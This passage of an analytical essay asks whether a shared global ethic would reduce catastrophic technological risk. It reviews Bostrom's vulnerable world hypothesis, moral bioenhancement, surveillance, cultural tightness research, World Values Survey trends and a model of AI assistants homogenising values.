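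His evidence is a novel and scholarship on totalitarian regimes. It includes no count of attackers, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the log-uniform model the effect would be modest, since doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 raises the risk by 8 per cent, the same amount that halving the residual removes. But if the technology is hard to use, doubling the number of people trying would nearly double the yearly risk. The coalition should worry about this if it means to impose its ethic through the police, because the campaign might create more enemies than converts.

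Motives matter more while few people can use the technology. A new biological technique might at first require special equipment and years of training, and Bostrom thinks that screening applicants to the relevant laboratories more closely could then meaningfully reduce the risk. But screening selects trustworthy people from the existing population, so it does not require the public to share a set of values.

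### States, crowds and accidents

A Type-2a danger involves far fewer people. During the Cold War, each superpower acquired submarine-based nuclear missiles that would probably survive a surprise attack, so striking first offered little safety. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Either side could have escaped destruction by attacking first, and mutual fear might have driven both towards a war that neither wanted. He suggests such a world would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few states would be difficult, but easier than converting almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

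This is his most favourable case for changing motives, though it does not require a common ethic. Finland and Sweden are at ease because neither expects the other to attack. Similar values may help produce that confidence but do not guarantee it. The Soviet Union and China both professed Marxism-Leninism, yet their troops fought each other on the Ussuri River in 1969. Even if one government becomes entirely peaceful, a rival that cannot tell still has a reason to strike first.

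Another of Bostrom's examples shows how rivalry can push people towards a disaster that none of them wants. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American project would surely have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait, and better values in Washington alone would not have removed that fear.

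Type-2b dangers involve ordinary self-interest. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and a great moral improvement doubles it to 2. The improvement prevents disaster only if the saving is between 1 and 2 per cent, because too few people would have acted for a smaller saving anyway, and enough would still act for a larger one.

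For people who earn $20,000 a year, doubling their restraint would prevent a disaster only if the technology saved each user between $200 and $400. A technology that saved them $300 would no longer be fatal, but one that saved them $1,000 still would be. Suppose the saving could be anything from 1 to 100 per cent of income, with each doubling equally likely, so that a saving of 1 to 2 per cent is as likely as one of 2 to 4 per cent. Doubling people's restraint would then prevent about 15 per cent of the disasters (ln 2 / ln 100). A tax larger than the saving would remove the financial incentive to use the technology for selfish and generous people alike, if governments everywhere collected it.

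People may be less selfish than Bostrom's example assumes. He bases the figure of less than 1 per cent partly on how little most people give to global charities, and he concedes in a note that they might sacrifice much more to avoid causing a harm than to provide a benefit. A society can also survive many selfish people when it faces a Type-2b danger, so long as they remain a minority, whereas a Type-1 danger leaves less room for them. Values that changed most people's behaviour would therefore help against Type-2b dangers even if thousands of people ignored them.

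Accidents are different again, because nobody has a bad motive to correct. American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. If they had made a similar mistake about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, their good intentions would not have helped. A shared commitment to caution might help, since it could persuade people to spend longer checking their calculations. Bostrom notes that caution in one country achieves little if less careful countries go on to develop the same technology, and worldwide caution would avoid that problem. But it would also delay many harmless inventions, because nobody knows in advance which inventions are dangerous.

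### Moral enhancement

Schooling is a weak way to change motives, but Bostrom allows that radically re-engineering human nature across the whole world would be different. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for something close to that in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They call for "moral bioenhancement", meaning genetic or other biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. Theirs is the best case for changing the values of whole populations, because they start from the danger of a few people bent on destruction and propose a remedy that might go deeper than education.

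They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools that affected only the people and places nearby. Modern technology can do harm across the world and far into the future, and this century it may give millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth. They conclude that extensive moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, since some people in a huge population are bound to want to use that power. In a passage quoted in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010), they add that if safe and effective enhancements are ever developed, they should be compulsory.

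Much of the argument depends on Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than helping. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization needed a ten-year campaign in every country to eradicate it. Someone who released a modified strain in the world's major airports could start an epidemic much faster. Harris replies that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu answer that killing him saves the world only until the next attempt, and only one attempt has to succeed.

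That answer is convincing, but the same asymmetry counts against their remedy. Suppose that a compulsory programme reaches 99 per cent of humanity and works on 99 per cent of the people it reaches. If would-be destroyers avoid it no more often than anyone else, about 160 of the original 8,000 remain, and risk falls by 44 per cent under the log-uniform model. In practice, someone planning mass murder has an unusually strong reason to avoid the treatment. Enhancement might do more against the Type-2b dangers that owe less to malice. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes deliberately destructive technologies from harms that grow out of apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. A treatment that made most people markedly more altruistic could reduce the harms from apathy without reaching everybody.

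Harris, a bioethicist, objects mainly on grounds of freedom. He starts from a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God describes man as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that goodness has to be a choice, so an intervention that made it impossible to do wrong would remove both autonomy and virtue.

Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement would preserve freedom on either of two views of free will. If freedom is compatible with causes that fully determine what a person does, enhancement takes no freedom away, because it only makes people more often determined to do what they think good, as the most virtuous people already are. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a person's choices, enhancement cannot be fully effective, and people remain free to do wrong. Either way, enhanced people would act for reasons and would not be robots.

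The first half of the reply seems right, since people do not usually think a kind man is unfree just because he could never bring himself to torture anyone. The second half protects freedom but reduces safety. If some enhanced people remain free to choose mass murder, a few may choose it, and a few may be enough to carry it out if the weapon is easy to use.

The dispute then moved to the God Machine, an imaginary computer that would close this gap by predicting people's decisions and preventing those that would lead to atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend it, arguing that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom they would lose. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that prevents people from choosing to be good can count as moral enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement,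 Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that people whose freedom of action is restricted might keep all their immoral motives and merely be unable to act on them. The God Machine would therefore guarantee safety by controlling conduct rather than by improving values.

Moral enhancement also faces practical objections. Harris doubts that a drug could weaken hatred of a racial group without also weakening a proper aversion to people who torture and kill. He adds that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. He also quotes Persson and Savulescu's own concession that biomedical treatment of moral dispositions is possible "only to a very small extent". The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) argues that if people are as morally deficient as the case for enhancement assumes, those same people would have to design and run the worldwide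 programme. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that holding back efforts to make people cleverer until they are morally better could delay the science that moral enhancement needs. Persson and Savulescu had already denied wanting to hold back those efforts and proposed pursuing both kinds of enhancement at once.

Even complete success would not give the coalition its single public ethic. Two people with the same strong altruism and sense of justice can still disagree about religion, property or how to raise children. Persson and Savulescu want people to share a few dispositions, and their argument gives no reason to standardise the rest.

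### Policing and global governance

Bostrom concludes that changing motives could usefully supplement other measures but would at best give very partial protection. His general remedies are preventive policing against individuals and global governance against states. He describes an extreme version of preventive policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

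Global governance would deal with dangers that policing cannot. An international authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to each state, a power similar to the one Baruch sought in 1946. It could also compel a reluctant state to police its own citizens, since one country without safeguards would expose everyone else to the pathogen. Bostrom notes that, for his argument, the authority need not be democratic and could be a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

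He thinks that waiting for a clear threat would be risky, because governments might have only days to respond and surveillance on this scale takes years to build. They could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but that would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who took control. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can work, just as three officers had to agree before the B-59 could fire its torpedo. He also lists milder steps for biology, including background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

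Bostrom acknowledges that the remedies could go wrong. Ubiquitous surveillance could help impose "a hegemonic ideology or an intolerant majority view" on every part of life. People who knew the state was recording them might become guarded and conventional. Global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity between states. If a world government fell under a pernicious ideology, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. The remedies could therefore cause the homogenisation that the coalition wants to bring about directly, and make its results permanent.

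He says almost nothing more about these costs because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the remedies are desirable overall. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that someone who looks for unappreciated benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for unappreciated dangers. It also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, because equally extreme and unlikely cases may support the opposite policy.

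A world government could cause the catastrophe itself. Under the Khmer Rouge, roughly a fifth or more of Cambodia's population died between 1975 and 1979. The same share of the world's population would exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Vietnam's army ended that regime by invading, but a world government would face no foreign army. It might also hold the only nuclear arsenal, which Bostrom suggests as a precaution against states that try to rearm. A civil war over control of that arsenal could be as destructive as a war between states. In a note, Bostrom considers whether an AI police force and robot labour could make rulers more likely to kill their own populations, since they would have less need for soldiers and workers. He adds that the same technology might weaken the motive for killing, since the rulers would be rich and secure without killing anyone.

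Suppose the vulnerable world hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true and a global surveillance state would remove the danger entirely. The state would make devastation less likely only if its own chance of causing devastation were below 10 per cent. Nobody can estimate either number well, and this rough comparison ignores the freedom people would lose even if the state never killed anyone. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but a later, less careful government could use the same system.

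### What each danger calls for

Nearly everyone already agrees that nobody should release a deadly pathogen. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so the policing he describes needs no new moral consensus. If 99.9999 per cent of the world's eight billion people agreed, 8,000 would still dissent. If the weapon is easy to use, the coalition would gain far more safety by controlling access to the kit and watching for its misuse than by teaching everyone else an ethic whose most important rule they already accept.

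Trust between a few governments would do more for safety where the danger is a first strike, though each would still want inspectors to confirm that the others had disarmed. Wider altruism would slightly reduce many small harms, but most of the reduction would come from taxes and enforceable limits. Preventing accidents takes caution and people who are free to check one another's calculations.

Values could also help indirectly, by making people willing to accept control. Bostrom notes that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and support stronger governance, even if the change stopped no attacker directly. This is a better argument for moral education than the hope of converting murderers. It requires a public willing to pay a tax or admit an inspector, and narrow agreement could be enough for that.

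## Are threats and global media making the world's values more alike?

The coalition in the pathogen case wants to create a common ethic on purpose. If the world's values were already converging, the coalition could wait, and its opponents would have to worry about a process that nobody had chosen and no parliament could vote down. Shared danger might push people to conform, and trade, travel and global media might spread one culture everywhere. AI language models might also make values more alike, because a handful of companies now supply hundreds of millions of people with answers and advice.

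### Danger and strict norms

People who face famine, floods, epidemics or invasion have to coordinate to survive, and strict norms help them do it. The psychologist Michele Gelfand therefore predicted in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011) that societies with dangerous histories would be "tight", with many strong norms and little tolerance of people who break them, while those with safer histories would be "loose", with weaker norms and more tolerance.

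She and her co-authors surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003, counting Hong Kong and the two former halves of Germany separately. About half were students. Respondents rated six statements about their country, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." National scores for strictness ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1. The researchers then compared the scores with records of past and present hardship, after allowing for national income. A correlation of 1 would mean that strictness and hardship rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they show no tendency to do so.

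| Hardship | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones and droughts | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Historical prevalence of disease | 0.36 |

Tight nations were also more likely to have autocratic governments (0.47) and to keep the death penalty (0.60).

These figures fit the theory but do not establish it. A correlation of 0.41 means threats from neighbours account statistically for only about 17 per cent of the differences in strictness. With about thirty nations, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from near zero to almost 0.7. Neighbouring countries also share climates, religions and wars, so they are not really independent cases. Gelfand acknowledges that cause and effect probably run in both directions. For instance, a government that punishes dissent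 at home might also quarrel more with its neighbours.

Even if danger makes societies stricter, it need not make them more alike. The survey measures how strong a country's norms are, not what they require. Norway (9.5), Turkey (9.2) and South Korea (10.0) have similar scores for strictness, yet they differ greatly over religion and the family.

An example shows how the two can differ. The variance of opinion across a population (the average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of the variance within countries and the variance between the countries' averages. Suppose people in two equally large countries rate the acceptability of divorce from 0 to 10, with national averages of 4 and 6 and a variance of 4 within each country. The variance between the averages is 1, so the total variance is 5.

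A danger then leads each country to enforce its own view more strictly. The variance within each country falls to 1, but the averages move apart to 3 and 7, so the variance between them rises to 4. The total variance is still 5. People now agree more with their compatriots, but the gap between the two countries has doubled. Gelfand warns that people in tight and loose societies may each see the other system as unjust or immoral, and that this could contribute to conflict.

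### What happens when the danger changes

A survey taken at one time cannot show whether danger causes strictness. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, tested this by creating a danger. For 28 days, 286 people in Spain played an online game in groups of six, with new groups every day. Each player received 100 points a day and chose how many to give up. If the group gave up at least 300 points in total, its members kept the rest. Otherwise, they risked losing everything. The risk was 90 per cent in one half of the experiment and 60 per cent in the other, and the order varied between players.

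Every day the researchers also asked players what they expected others to give and what they thought others considered right. They counted a norm as strong if these expectations were shared and accurate, and if only a narrow range of contributions seemed acceptable. On a scale combining these measures, where random answers would score 0.42, norms averaged 0.80 under the higher risk and 0.72 under the lower. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. Groups reached the target 75 per cent of the time under the higher risk and 48 per cent under the lower.

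Players whose risk fell reduced their contributions gradually, while those whose risk rose adjusted at once. On their first day at 60 per cent, players who had started at 90 per cent gave an average of 49.3 points. Players who had faced the lower risk from the start were giving 46.7 points after two weeks. The first group's contributions then fell by about a third of a point a day, a rate that would close the gap in roughly eight days.

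A norm can leave people worse off if it outlasts the danger it guards against. If a group in this game shares the burden equally, each member keeps 50 points for certain. If nobody gives anything, each member keeps 100 points unless disaster strikes, which averages 10 points at a 90 per cent risk, 40 at 60 per cent and 80 at 20 per cent. So when the risk is below 50 per cent, people keep fewer points on average by following the norm than they would if nobody gave. Szekely and colleagues suggest that harmful norms of cooperation could arise under such conditions, but they did not test this.

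The experiment is good evidence that a danger can strengthen the norm for dealing with it. It is weaker evidence about conformity in general, since nobody measured whether the players became stricter about dress or religion. Contributions also settled close to 50 points because 300 divided by six is 50. Separate societies may arrive at the same rule when a danger has one obvious remedy, but few moral questions have such an obvious remedy.

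### Strictness during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers repeat the test with a real danger. Researchers had completed a survey of social norms in 43 countries in December 2019, just before the pandemic. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran it again in the same countries between March and July 2020, with 30,431 respondents in all. The team, which included Gelfand, recorded in advance its prediction that tightness would rise.

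Tightness fell slightly instead, by 0.11 standard deviations, and in 35 of the 43 countries it did not change significantly. Norms about stealing shared resources or listening to music at a funeral showed no consistent change, and respondents reported punishing rule-breakers slightly less often. Only hand-washing norms clearly strengthened. Respondents were asked in which of six situations people should wash their hands, and they chose 4.5 on average, up from 4.1 before the pandemic, an increase of 0.32 standard deviations. The average rose in 41 of the 42 countries with usable answers.

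Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the Spanish game with 293 new players in June 2020 and got a similar result (*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*). Norms were slightly stronger than in 2018, but players gave about as much, met the target about as often and had similar views about how much they should give.

Andrighetto and colleagues do not think these results refute the older theory. They suggest that general strictness changes slowly, and that each danger may strengthen only the norms most relevant to it. Epidemics would then strengthen norms about hygiene, earthquakes would strengthen norms about mutual aid, and a society that had faced many dangers would end up strict about many things. This would explain both the historical correlations and the small changes of 2020. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results,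 and a few months of data cannot confirm it. Their samples also came mainly from cities and included many students, who had less to fear from the virus than older people.

Whether conformity relaxes once a threat has passed seems to depend on the kind of conformity. Norms about a particular behaviour can loosen within months. In *Risk, sanctions and norm change*, Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini (2024) tracked expectations about social distancing from June 2021 to February 2022. These expectations partly followed the risk as it fell and rose again, although they recovered with some delay.

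Countries' general strictness hardly changes. National tightness scores from 2019 correlate at 0.89 with those from 2000 to 2003. If centuries of hardship created the differences between countries, those differences may also take a very long time to fade. *Across-Time Change and Variation in Cultural Tightness-Looseness* cites research showing that very tight and very loose nations both have lower happiness, worse health and lower output per person than moderate ones. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that maximum strictness is a harmless precaution.

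The coalition can take some comfort from this literature. Andrighetto and colleagues cite evidence that looser societies were less successful at limiting cases and deaths early in the pandemic. A habit of following rules may therefore save lives when the pathogen kit appears, and that habit does not require a common ethic.

### The same measures in different countries

Government policies became more alike much faster than citizens' values did. In the spring of 2020, most governments closed schools, banned large gatherings and restricted travel within a few weeks of one another. Poland, India and Saudi Arabia all closed their schools in March, although their people disagree about religion, the position of women and how a country should choose its rulers. Governments acted alike partly because they faced the same virus, and probably also because they imitated one another, since a minister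 with little information and a few days to decide can at least see what other ministers are doing.

Countries were able to act alike so quickly because they didn't first have to agree in their values, which would have taken generations. A government can decide in an afternoon to close schools and justify it by whatever its own public cares about, such as protecting the old, sparing the hospitals or keeping order. Governments can reach this kind of narrow agreement, on the measure but not the reasons for it, without a treaty. They can also reverse such measures quickly, and most eventually reopened their schools, though whether they give up the emergency powers behind the measures is a separate question.

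Similar measures do not seem to have led to stricter norms either. Andrighetto and colleagues compared countries using a published index of the severity of government restrictions. Neither tightness nor hand-washing norms increased more in countries with more severe restrictions. Fear of the disease predicted the change in hand-washing norms better than government policy did. With only 43 countries, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and a few months may be too short for restrictions to change what people think is right.

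### Forty years of the World Values Survey

After the Cold War, some writers expected globalisation to spread liberal and individualist values to every country. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed changes in values mainly to wealth, arguing that as people become secure, they care less about obedience and more about expressing themselves. Samuel Huntington, by contrast, expected divisions to harden between civilisations with different religions and histories.

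Researchers can compare these predictions using the World Values Survey. Its interviewers carried out seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, each with a new sample meant to represent each participating country's adults. They questioned 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. All seven rounds included the same 40 questions about values, on subjects such as divorce, confidence in churches and the qualities children should learn.

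There are two ways to check whether countries have moved together or apart:

- Value variation takes one question at a time. It is the standard deviation of the countries' average answers, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. If it grows, countries are diverging on that question.
- Value distinctiveness takes one country at a time. It is the distance between that country's average answers and the median for all countries. If it grows, the country is moving away from the middle of the world.

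Both measures rose. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, and most sharply on those about individual freedom and tolerance:

| Question | Increase in variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 141 per cent |
| Whether prostitution is justifiable | 94 per cent |
| Whether euthanasia is justifiable | 61 per cent |
| Whether obedience is an important quality in children | 42 per cent |

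Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent when interviewers first asked to 18 per cent in the country's latest survey round, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Both countries became more accepting of divorce, but Australia changed much faster. The average acceptability of divorce, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

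Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. The acceptability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Inglehart's theory describes Western countries better than Asian ones. Other influences, such as Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997, may have contributed to the difference.

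Huntington's prediction was more accurate in one respect, because neighbouring countries have grown more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similarity in values more than doubled over the seven rounds, from 0.16 to 0.35 in standardised units. The first figure is based on only 11 countries, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Countries with similar religions also hold similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location. The world seems to be dividing into regional groups, so people can see values converge in their own region even as they diverge worldwide.

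Countries whose citizens agree more among themselves also tend to have values further from the world's median, consistent with the earlier arithmetic about divorce. Swedes and Norwegians increasingly agree that divorce and abortion are acceptable, while people in China and Ghana have formed a consensus on different values. Indians and South Africans disagree more among themselves, and their national averages are closer to the middle. The association is weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.07), but a government that made its own people's values more alike should not expect to bring them closer to the rest of the world's.

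Global media has had little visible effect on values, partly because some governments ban or regulate foreign programmes and audiences often prefer national or regional ones. There is also no clear evidence that people who watch foreign films and television adopt the values in them. Schooling seems to be a stronger influence, since people with more education tend to be culturally closer to Americans. But they may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that schooling changed them.

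### How much the survey can show

The average divergence was small. Value distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 0.02 over the whole period. The 141 per cent increase for homosexuality is large partly because Western countries were not far ahead of the others in the early 1980s. Changes in which countries were surveyed do not explain the trend, which also appears among the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds.

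Divergence has slowed as well. Variation on the most divisive questions grew mainly over the first five rounds and then levelled off. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were more spread out in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the spread did not change significantly in the 2010s. Statistical models suggest that divergence slowed gradually rather than stopping suddenly.

This leaves open the possibility that countries are on the same path at different times. Suppose that acceptance of some practice follows the same S-shaped curve everywhere, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off near 1, but that one country is forty years behind another. If the leading country passes the halfway point in 2000, a standard curve of this kind (a logistic curve with a time scale of twenty years) gives these results:

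| Year | Leading country | Following country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 2000 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2060 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 2100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Two countries could diverge strongly from 1980 to 2020 and still be heading for the same values, if one changes later than the other. Canada and Hong Kong could be such a pair. Pakistan and Australia fit less well, because they moved in opposite directions on obedience. Average answers to the seven most divisive questions, taken together, also barely changed across Asia and Africa over the four decades, which is hard to reconcile with a shared path unless the delay is very long. Forty years of data cannot settle whether values will converge, but they shift the burden of proof onto people who expect convergence.

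Another reply is that officials, scientists and executives may be converging even while the public is not. They attend similar universities, read the same journals and meet at the same conferences, and the link between education and American values also suggests this. A change confined to the top few per cent would barely show in a national average. But global value lock-in concerns powerful actors, and these are the people who would write a common curriculum or decide how to control a dangerous technology, so their agreement may matter more than the public's disagreement.

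The survey's forty questions also concern matters that people know are disputed. Some of the deepest similarities may lie in things that hardly anybody thinks to question, such as compulsory schooling, salaried work, or the idea that every territory should belong to a state. The economist Robin Hanson worries that too few separate cultures remain for selection between them to work, and his argument depends more on these similarities than on attitudes to divorce. The survey also counts every country once, so a change in New Zealand affects the result as much as a change in India, and the result does not measure how alike two randomly chosen people are. These are good reasons not to treat the survey as proof that diversity is secure, but they are not evidence of convergence, which would require repeated surveys of elites or some way to measure unspoken assumptions.

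### AI assistants

A television channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone, but an AI assistant answers each user separately and can adapt to what that user already thinks. It might make people's values more alike by giving everyone similar advice, or preserve their differences by agreeing with each user.

AI assistants can change people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. The paper also reports that GPT-4, when given basic facts about its audience, was more persuasive than human opponents 64 per cent of the time. It adds that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for at least two months.

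None of these experiments measured whether people became more alike. An assistant that talks believers out of many different conspiracy theories may bring them closer to a common view, whereas one that argues for whatever side its user prefers would move people apart. To detect convergence, researchers have to test whether users who share a model end up closer together than those who do not. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes nearer to this, since it found a fall in conceptual diversity in real chatbot conversations, but that finding concerns the content of chats, and people can ask for similar kinds of help without holding similar values.

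Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, approach the question with a mathematical model. It is a theory of what could happen and uses no data about real people's values. Each person in the model has a set of values, V, and an assistant with its own picture of those values, M. The person's circumstances also determine a set of values, E, that would serve them best. Leaving out small random changes, a person's values shift at each step by:

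change in V = a(M − V) + s(N − V) + l(E − V)

N is the average of the values held by the person's neighbours in a social network. The numbers a, s and l are the strengths of the pulls towards the assistant's picture, the neighbours, and what the person learns from experience, respectively. The assistant updates its picture by closing a fraction, λ, of the distance between M and V.

The assistant's knowledge of its user always comes from the past, so it slows people's adaptation to a changing world. If circumstances change at a steady rate, a person ends up (a + λ)/(λl) steps behind. With the model's standard learning settings (l = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), a person the assistant does not influence is 20 steps behind. The delay grows to 40 steps with an influence of a = 0.1 and to 120 with a = 0.5. The delay is shorter if the assistant updates faster. Raising λ to 0.5 while keeping a at 0.1 reduces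 it to 24 steps.

This is a form of stagnation, but it does not make people more alike. The result about sameness comes from a separate part of the analysis, in which circumstances stay fixed but differ between groups. Suppose that one group would do best with a value of +1 and another with −1. If each group were a single person connected to the other, solving the equation would put them at plus and minus 1/(1 + 2s/l). The outcome depends on how strong social influence is compared with learning from experience:

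| Social influence divided by learning (s/l) | Where the two groups settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 1 | +0.33 and −0.33 |
| 5 | +0.09 and −0.09 |
| 20 | +0.02 and −0.02 |

As social influence grows, both groups' values approach zero, a compromise that suits neither group. With the model's standard settings, a person whose values are one unit from the best ones gets only about 14 per cent of the benefit the best ones would bring. Tomašev and colleagues call this convergence "normative mode collapse" and prove that it happens with any number of groups in a connected network. When social influence is overwhelming, everyone adopts the average of what would suit each group, and the average loss is larger the more the groups' circumstances differ.

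The assistants play no part in that result, because once values have settled, M equals V and the assistant's pull disappears from the equation. The pressure to agree comes entirely from other people. A personal assistant that holds its user to past values should slow convergence on the common average, as it slows every other change.

In an extension of the model, where a developer builds one set of values into all its assistants, Tomašev and colleagues find that AI does pull groups towards a common centre, even when people hardly influence one another. If the developer's pull takes the same form as the other influences in the model and is as strong as learning from experience, simple algebra shows that a person without neighbours ends up halfway between the developer's values and the ones that would suit them. Users who want an assistant with other values could switch to a competitor, but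 that helps only if the competitor has chosen different values.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how far it applies to the real world. First, experience in the model always moves people towards what is best for them, whereas real people often learn the wrong lesson, and on moral questions there may be no such signal. Second, "best" means only well suited to the social environment, so a dissenter in an unjust society would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues explicitly decline to draw ethical conclusions from their measure. They also note that real social networks retain a good deal of variety. Data from the World Values Survey are consistent with this, since values diverged during the decades in which the internet connected most of the world, which should not have happened if social influence between countries had been overwhelming.

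### Does convergence need a deliberate policy?

Neither danger nor global media seems likely to produce the common ethic the coalition wants within the few years it has. The pandemic frightened people in almost every country at once but hardly changed any norms except those about hygiene. After four decades of trade and broadcasting, countries' values were slightly further apart. If the coalition wants one set of values worldwide, it will have to promote them deliberately, and the pandemic surveys suggest that strict rules alone would not spread them quickly.

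The European Union offers a milder example of what institutions can do. Its members' values have grown more alike and further from those of Central Asian countries. Members joined voluntarily and candidates had to meet standards of democracy and law to enter, so countries already changing in the same direction were more likely to want to join and to qualify. This makes it hard to tell how much membership contributed to the convergence. Even if membership caused all of it, the convergence took decades and was limited to one region.

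Opponents of a common ethic still have some reason for concern, because values might converge among elites or through AI without anyone wanting it. A company that chooses how its assistant discusses religion, abortion or obedience may be thinking only about complaints, lawsuits and sales. If several large companies make similar choices for similar reasons, the effect could resemble a worldwide curriculum that no one voted for and that has no end date. So far, only a model and evidence that assistants can persuade people support this possibility. Regularly asking heavy users and non-users of assistants in many countries the same questions about their values could show whether it is happening.

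## How could a temporary convergence become permanent?

The coalition in the pathogen case promises that its common ethic will last only until the danger passes. Rulers have imposed a single doctrine many times, and they seldom chose to give it up. Most of those doctrines eventually lost their hold because the rulers died, lost wars or faced revolts. Advanced AI might protect a future regime from all three.

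### Enforcing a doctrine

The state of Qin conquered the last of its Chinese rivals in 221 BC. It governed by Legalism, a doctrine that relied on strict laws and harsh punishments instead of the moral example of rulers. In 213 BC the First Emperor ordered his subjects to hand over privately owned copies of the Confucian classics for burning. He died three years later, and rebels brought down the dynasty within four more years. Scholars recovered many of the texts from hidden copies and from memory, and about seventy years after the Qin fell, Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty made the classics the basis of official learning. However, the Han kept much of the Qin's administrative system, which therefore outlasted Legalism.

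Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but she died in 1558 after five years on the throne. Her half-sister Elizabeth reversed the policy with the Act of Uniformity of 1559 and then reigned for another 44 years, long enough for a generation to grow up with Anglican services. A Catholic minority still survived, served by priests who had trained abroad. After another Act of Uniformity in 1662, many clergy who refused to conform led congregations outside the Church. Parliament gave up on full uniformity in 1689, when it allowed most Protestant dissenters to worship in their own way.

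The campaign against the Cathars succeeded completely, but only after a twenty-year crusade and roughly another century in which inquisitors hunted down the surviving believers.

These three cases suggest, though they are too few to prove, that force works best when it continues for generations and dissenters have no refuge. The Qin and Mary each had only a few years to use force, and English Catholics could study in France. A worldwide ethic would leave dissenters no foreign country to go to, so the coalition would mainly need to keep using force for generations.

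### Whether governments give emergency powers back

Modern governments often claim extra powers by declaring a state of emergency, which strengthens the executive and may suspend some rights. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* describes a theory that these powers work like a ratchet, in which governments expand them in a crisis, grow used to them, and never fully give them up.

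Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) found in *When Democracy has a Fever* that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A second edition, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 per cent. If, for example, 4 in every 100 democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would mean 7 in 100 eroding under a state of emergency, so most would still not erode.

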